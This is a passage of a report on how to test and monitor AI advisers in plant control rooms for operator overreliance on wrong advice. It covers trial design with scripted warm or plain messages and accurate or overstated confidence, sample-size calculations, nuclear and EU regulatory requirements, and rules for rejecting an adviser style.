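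| To settle it | Field operator reads gauge on tower. | Judgement, supported by evidence that people check more when it is easy |
| Deadline | Stop feed at 02:30 unless gauge shows normal level. | Judgement |

Designers must also use judgement in ordering the lines. During an alarm flood, the software could put the deadline and the evidence against the diagnosis at the top. The message has 43 words and takes about 11 seconds to read, compared with 4 seconds for the original, but the operator no longer has to search other screens for the flow readings. The software should reserve the full format for advice that could do serious harm if wrong, because five lines about every sticking valve would become a nuisance.

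The new message differs from the old one in content as well as style. The old message told the operator to continue the feed indefinitely, while the new one makes stopping the default if nobody checks. If the operator believes the wrong diagnosis but keeps to the deadline, the tower will contain 90 cubic metres at 02:30 and still have room for 20 more. If the transmitter is faulty, the plant loses only a few minutes of a field operator's time. Stopping the feed is not safe in every process, so engineers would have to choose the default action for each hazard in advance.

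Software that can calculate a mismatch of 60 cubic metres an hour should also use it in the diagnosis, so a well-designed adviser would not diagnose a transmitter fault here. The "Against" line is more useful when the evidence is less clear. At Texas City, it would have shown the conflicting feed and outlet readings side by side, but the "To settle it" line would have directed someone to an unreadable sight glass. The adviser therefore needs an up-to-date list of out-of-service instruments, which someone at the plant has to maintain.

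## How to test an adviser with plant operators

Parts of the rewritten tower message are based on judgement, because nobody has tried them with plant operators. A plant could test an adviser by running it in a simulator, giving operators some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The same trial could show whether a warmer tone or a higher confidence figure makes operators follow wrong advice more often.

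### What existing rules ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review how well control rooms suit the people who work in them. Its main test is integrated system validation, which O'Hara (2021) defines as performance-based testing of whether the hardware, software and staff together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. This definition permits scenarios that show operators a wrong diagnosis but does not require them. Bye argues that validation requirements should depend on how people use a system, not on whether it contains AI. On that view, a chat-based adviser needs the same tests as any other diagnostic aid.

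Idaho National Laboratory's GONUKE framework includes this validation among twelve kinds of evaluation, from the first design review to tracking operating trends after installation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to language models. It covers four phases, which are data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, evaluators ask whether the system is built right, whether it works as intended and how it compares with others. Either software or people can check each question, which makes 24 families of evaluation. The most relevant are workflow testing with users and comparative studies with people in the loop, but GAINE leaves the choice of specific tests to future guidance.

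Most of the human checks in GAINE concern the model's accuracy, such as having a subject expert rate its answers. An expert asked to look for errors is in a very different position from an operator with thirty alarms on the screen. GAINE also allows lighter evaluation of minor updates, and a change of tone could easily be classed as minor.

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, and can disregard or override it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the application dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built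 into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Many students in the life-support experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a plant, context includes staffing and alarm load, which the adviser's vendor does not control.

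Many plant advisers may also fall outside the provision. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that an infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component and it meets further conditions. The infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a refinery's adviser would probably have to qualify by another route. In draft examples, the European Commission treats a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages as not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. The Commission adds that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This overlooks operators who act on a wrong warning, or who stop looking for problems because no warning has come.

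| Rule or framework | What it asks for | Trial with wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated system validation | Performance tests of staff and equipment together | Not in O'Hara's definition, but a scenario could include one |
| GONUKE | A selection from 12 kinds of evaluation | Not specified |
| GAINE | A selection from 24 families of evaluation | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of automation bias and the power to override | Not required |

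A plant that wants to know how operators respond to wrong advice will therefore have to decide on the trial itself.

### One message, two states of the plant

Experimenters can use the same message as both right and wrong advice by changing the state of the plant. Suppose the adviser reports a faulty level transmitter. In one version of the scenario, the transmitter really has failed, and the flow meters show 60 cubic metres an hour going in and 60 coming out. In the other, the tower is filling, and the outlet meter shows zero. Because the message is identical in both versions, the operator can only judge whether it is right by checking the readings.

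Each operator would consult the adviser 40 times. Eight of the adviser's messages would each be paired with two versions of the plant, one in which the advice is right and one in which it is wrong. Each operator would see four of these messages when the advice is right and four when it is wrong. Another operator would get the reverse, so that an unusually hard scenario would not distort the comparison. The adviser would be right in the other 32 consultations, and therefore in 90% of consultations overall.

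Tone and stated confidence each need two levels:

| | Accurate confidence | Overstated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | This message concerns the distillation tower now starting up. Faulty level transmitter. Confidence: 90%. | This message concerns the distillation tower now starting up. Faulty level transmitter. Confidence: 99%. |
| Warm | I'm so glad to be working through this with you! Faulty level transmitter. Confidence: 90%. | I'm so glad to be working through this with you! Faulty level transmitter. Confidence: 99%. |

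The experimenters randomly assign operators to the four versions. The plain messages open with a neutral sentence so that they take as long to read as the warm ones. If operators accept more errors from the warm versions, neither reading time nor the confidence figure can explain the difference.

The trial should use messages written in advance, because a language model told to be warm might also change its diagnosis. Engineers should compare the two messages in each pair and mark any difference in their factual content about the plant. Pak and colleagues' polite quiz answers would have benefited from this check. A scripted trial measures only how people respond to tone, so the plant would still have to test the finished product with its live messages, in case warmth also makes its diagnoses worse.

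Two of the four wrong messages should arrive in a quiet period and two during an alarm flood, when operators have the most reason to skip a check. The simulator should stop before the tower overflows or the level settles, because operators in a plant seldom find out so quickly whether the advice was right.

### What to record

| Measure | In the tower scenario | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The operator leaves the feed on for three minutes after the message | Counting only clicks on an "accept" button |
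| Checks made | Opens the outlet flow, phones the field | Assuming that an operator who opened a display took it in |
| Time to action | Seconds until the first control change or call | Treating faster as better when the advice is wrong |
| Situation awareness | "What is the outlet flow? Where will the level be in ten minutes?" | Asking the groups different questions |

The awareness questions should come after the operator has accepted or rejected the advice, because a question about the outlet flow would prompt the operator to check it. The person scoring the answers should not know which adviser style the operator saw. The formaldehyde-plant experiment broke both this rule and the rule about identical questions.

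Acceptance of right and wrong advice, counted separately, gives the signal detection measures of sensitivity and response bias. Accuracy alone would hide the difference between them, although 16 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* report it. Ten of those studies also use a finer pair of measures, which require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards:

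relative AI reliance = switches to the adviser's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the adviser was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the adviser was wrong

These measures distinguish the adviser's influence from coincidental agreement. Suppose operators end up with the adviser's wrong diagnosis in 40 of 100 trials. If they had already made the same mistake unaided in 25 trials and been right in the other 75, the adviser changed their diagnosis in only 15. They kept their correct diagnosis in 60 of those 75 trials, so relative self-reliance is 60 ÷ 75 = 80%.

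Asking operators to answer before they see the advice is itself a way to reduce overreliance, so the main trial should show the advice immediately, as it would appear in the plant. Randomly assigning operators to adviser styles makes the groups about equally likely to make mistakes on their own, so a difference in how often they accept the advice still reflects the style. A short block at the end, in which operators answer first, could provide the finer measures of reliance.

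### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

A questionnaire is far cheaper than a simulator, but it measures an attitude rather than reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing workload.

Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025), participants followed emergency procedures in a simulated nuclear control room with two kinds of automation. One acted only when they consented, and the other acted unless they objected. Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two, but participants responded faster with the second kind on some tasks.

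An average trust rating can also hide a minority of operators who accept a dangerous amount of wrong advice. For example, two operators might both rate their trust at 8 out of 10, but one accepts 10% of the wrong advice because she checks everything, while the other accepts 60% because he checks nothing.

Questionnaires are still worth the few minutes they take. Watkins and colleagues found that people's general trust in automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they interacted with it. Experimenters could use questionnaire scores to make sure no group starts out more trusting than another.

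### How many operators

The number depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose operators accept 30% of wrong advice from the plain adviser, and the plant wants to know if a warm one raises this to 45%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160 wrong-advice trials

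The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance level and power. The next term in the formula measures how much acceptance varies by chance, and the divisor is the square of the effect.

This assumes 160 independent trials, but decisions by the same operator are correlated because some people accept more advice than others. If that correlation is 0.2 and each operator completes four trials, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, to 256, which requires 64 operators. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, each operator has to complete 40 consultations to encounter four of its errors.

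| Wrong-advice trials per operator | Consultations per operator | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 20 | 96 |
| 4 | 40 | 64 |
| 8 | 80 | 48 |
| 20 | 200 | 39 |

Each additional trial per person reduces the required group size by less, and no number of trials would bring it below 32. More trials also affect operators' behavior. An operator who catches the first error will probably be more careful afterwards, so the analysis should report results for the first wrong message separately.

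An adviser that was wrong 2% of the time would need 200 consultations to produce four errors. The experimenters could save time by making it wrong more often, and at a 50% error rate eight consultations would be enough. But operators would soon become warier of it than they would be of an adviser that is nearly always right. Even a 10% error rate may make them too wary.

The four-way design needs 128 operators, 32 for each version. Every operator counts in both the comparison of tones and the comparison of confidence figures, so each comparison has 64 operators on either side. Testing whether warmth does more harm when combined with overstated confidence would take about four times as many operators, assuming the interaction is also 15 points. Detecting a rise half as large, from 30% to 37.5%, would also take about four times as many.

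Correct advice is easier to study because operators see so much of it. Each operator sees 36 correct messages, so a group of 64 gives the equivalent of 288 independent trials if the correlation is again 0.2. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 80% to 89% takes about 250.

At six minutes per consultation, each operator spends four hours in the simulator, and the whole trial takes 512 hours.

### Ways round the shortage of operators

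Few plants have 128 console operators, and fewer could spare them. The Halden study of licensed operators had five crews.

In a within-person design, each operator uses both the warm and the plain adviser, on different days. Operators are compared with themselves, so differences between people matter less. With two wrong messages in each tone, comparing the tones would take about 64 operators instead of 128. However, one session can affect the next. An operator who catches the warm adviser in an error on Monday may distrust the plain one on Thursday. Half of the operators should start with each tone, which balances this carry-over but doesn't remove it. Operators who see both tones may also guess what the experiment is testing.

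Several companies could also pool their results. Eight sites with 16 operators each would provide the full 128. All the sites would have to use the same messages, error rate and definition of acceptance, and each would have to test every style. If one site tested only the warm adviser and another only the plain one, a difference in results might come from the sites' training or staffing.

Testing operators in crews is also difficult, because an operator who has just heard the shift leader's opinion is no longer deciding independently. According to Watkins and colleagues, in some experiments at the NRC's test facility, a formerly licensed operator joined the research team and played the senior operator to keep participants' experiences as similar as possible. In a trial of an adviser, this person would follow a script and never comment on whether the advice was sound.

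### Can students stand in for operators?

Researchers rely heavily on novices rather than professionals, and novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Nuclear researchers have begun to examine how far this is justified.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen reactor simulator. Both groups checked instruments, watched for a change and operated controls. Another 30 experts worked through a longer emergency procedure on a simulator with conventional panels. Watkins and colleagues describe the people in that part of the programme as formerly licensed operators.

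| Group | Rated overall workload low | Rated it high |
|---|---|---|
| Students, touchscreen | 58% | 8% |
| Experts, touchscreen | 61% | 6% |
| Experts, conventional panels | 40% | 40% |

Students and experts on the same simulator did not differ significantly in overall workload or in heart and brain measurements. The two groups of experts differed more from each other, but both the panels and the procedure changed between those groups, so either change could be the reason.

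The students and experts were similar partly because the researchers, following a principle they call "equal but different", simplified the environment and the procedure to give students about the same workload as professionals. The comparison included only 18 experts, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. On a more detailed questionnaire, the experts did report less of some kinds of demand than the students.

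More importantly, the study measured workload, not reliance on advice. Students may find a task as tiring as operators do but accept a diagnosis much more readily, because they have no experience to check it against. Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence suggests this. Idaho National Laboratory has made related comparisons. Yang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise*, describe how the laboratory uses simplified simulators to collect data on human error. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, set out to compare professional and student operators on one of these simulators. A similar comparison using deliberately wrong advice would be more useful here.

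For now, students are best used for screening. They should first learn which readings expose each wrong message and pass a test on them, or the trial will measure their ignorance of the plant. If the warm adviser makes trained students accept many more errors, the plant can drop it without running the trial with operators, since it loses little by keeping plain wording. A reassuring result from students should count for less, and the plant would still need to repeat the trial with operators.

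A small group of operators can provide a rough check. If twenty operators each saw four wrong messages, the measured acceptance rate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice if operators accept 30% of wrong messages where students accept 60%, but far too imprecise to compare two tones.

### Monitoring after installation

Operators may treat an adviser differently once they have used it for a year. GAINE's monitoring phase covers whether a system still works for its users and whether its performance has drifted, and it includes periodic audits of how people use it. For a plant adviser, the log suggested earlier, which holds recommendations, responses and causes, should also record each message's style and stated confidence, and the readings the operator opened.

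The cause is the hardest entry in the log to fill in. Engineers usually investigate it when something has gone wrong or an operator disputes the advice. Wrong advice that an operator accepted without harm tends to go unnoticed, so the log makes operators look better at catching errors than they are. To correct for this, engineers could investigate one in ten messages, chosen at random, whether or not the operator accepted the advice.

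Even in a good log, an adviser's errors accumulate slowly. An adviser that gives 200 recommendations a month and is wrong in 5% of them makes ten errors a month. If engineers traced every recommendation, they would need 16 months to collect 160 errors. If they traced one in ten, they would find about one error a month. A record with no accepted errors can also mislead, because even if operators accepted none of 30 wrong recommendations, their true acceptance rate could still be nearly 10%.

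A plant can use the log to check whether the adviser's error rate is rising, but a regular simulator test is a better way to track how operators respond to the adviser. The plant could add two wrong messages to each operator's annual refresher training, mixed with enough correct ones to keep the error rate realistic. It should also repeat the test after any change to the model or its instructions, including one that alters only the tone.

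Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", in which an adviser would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. This would be close to the trial described here if it were done in a simulator, but it would be reckless in a running plant unless every bad suggestion were harmless and the software withdrew it before anyone could act on it.

### A rule for rejecting a style

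Before anyone sees the data, the plant's safety staff should write a rule for what result would rule out a style. Four measures, two comparisons and two levels of workload make 16 possible tests. If the tests were independent and the styles had no effect, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result, and a vendor could pick whichever result suited the product. The main measure should therefore be acceptance of wrong advice.

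A rule that rejects a warm adviser only if it significantly raises acceptance of errors rewards weak experiments, because effects are seldom significant in small trials. Suppose that, with 64 operators per group, operators accept 30% of the plain adviser's errors and 34% of the warm one's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14, so the difference is not significant. The vendor could truthfully report no significant effect, even though the warm adviser might be considerably worse.

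It is safer to require evidence that the friendlier style is harmless, since the plant can always use the plain one. The plant could set a limit of 10 percentage points and reject any style whose confidence interval includes a larger rise. The warm adviser in this example would fail. This stricter rule needs a bigger trial, with about 132 operators per group to give a harmless style an 80% chance of passing. A plant that cannot recruit that many, even jointly with other plants, would keep the plain style.

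If operators follow more correct recommendations under one style of adviser, that should count in the style's favour only if engineers have decided beforehand, for each hazard, how many additional errors they would accept in return. For example, they might accept one additional error for every twenty additional correct recommendations followed when the advice is about saving steam, but none when the advice is to dismiss a high-level alarm.

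The same approach works after installation. If 30 operators each meet two wrong messages in their annual training, the plant could return to plain wording whenever they accept more than 40% of those messages. If the true acceptance rate were still 30%, chance alone would trigger the rule in roughly 6% of years, and a false trigger would only make the screen less friendly.
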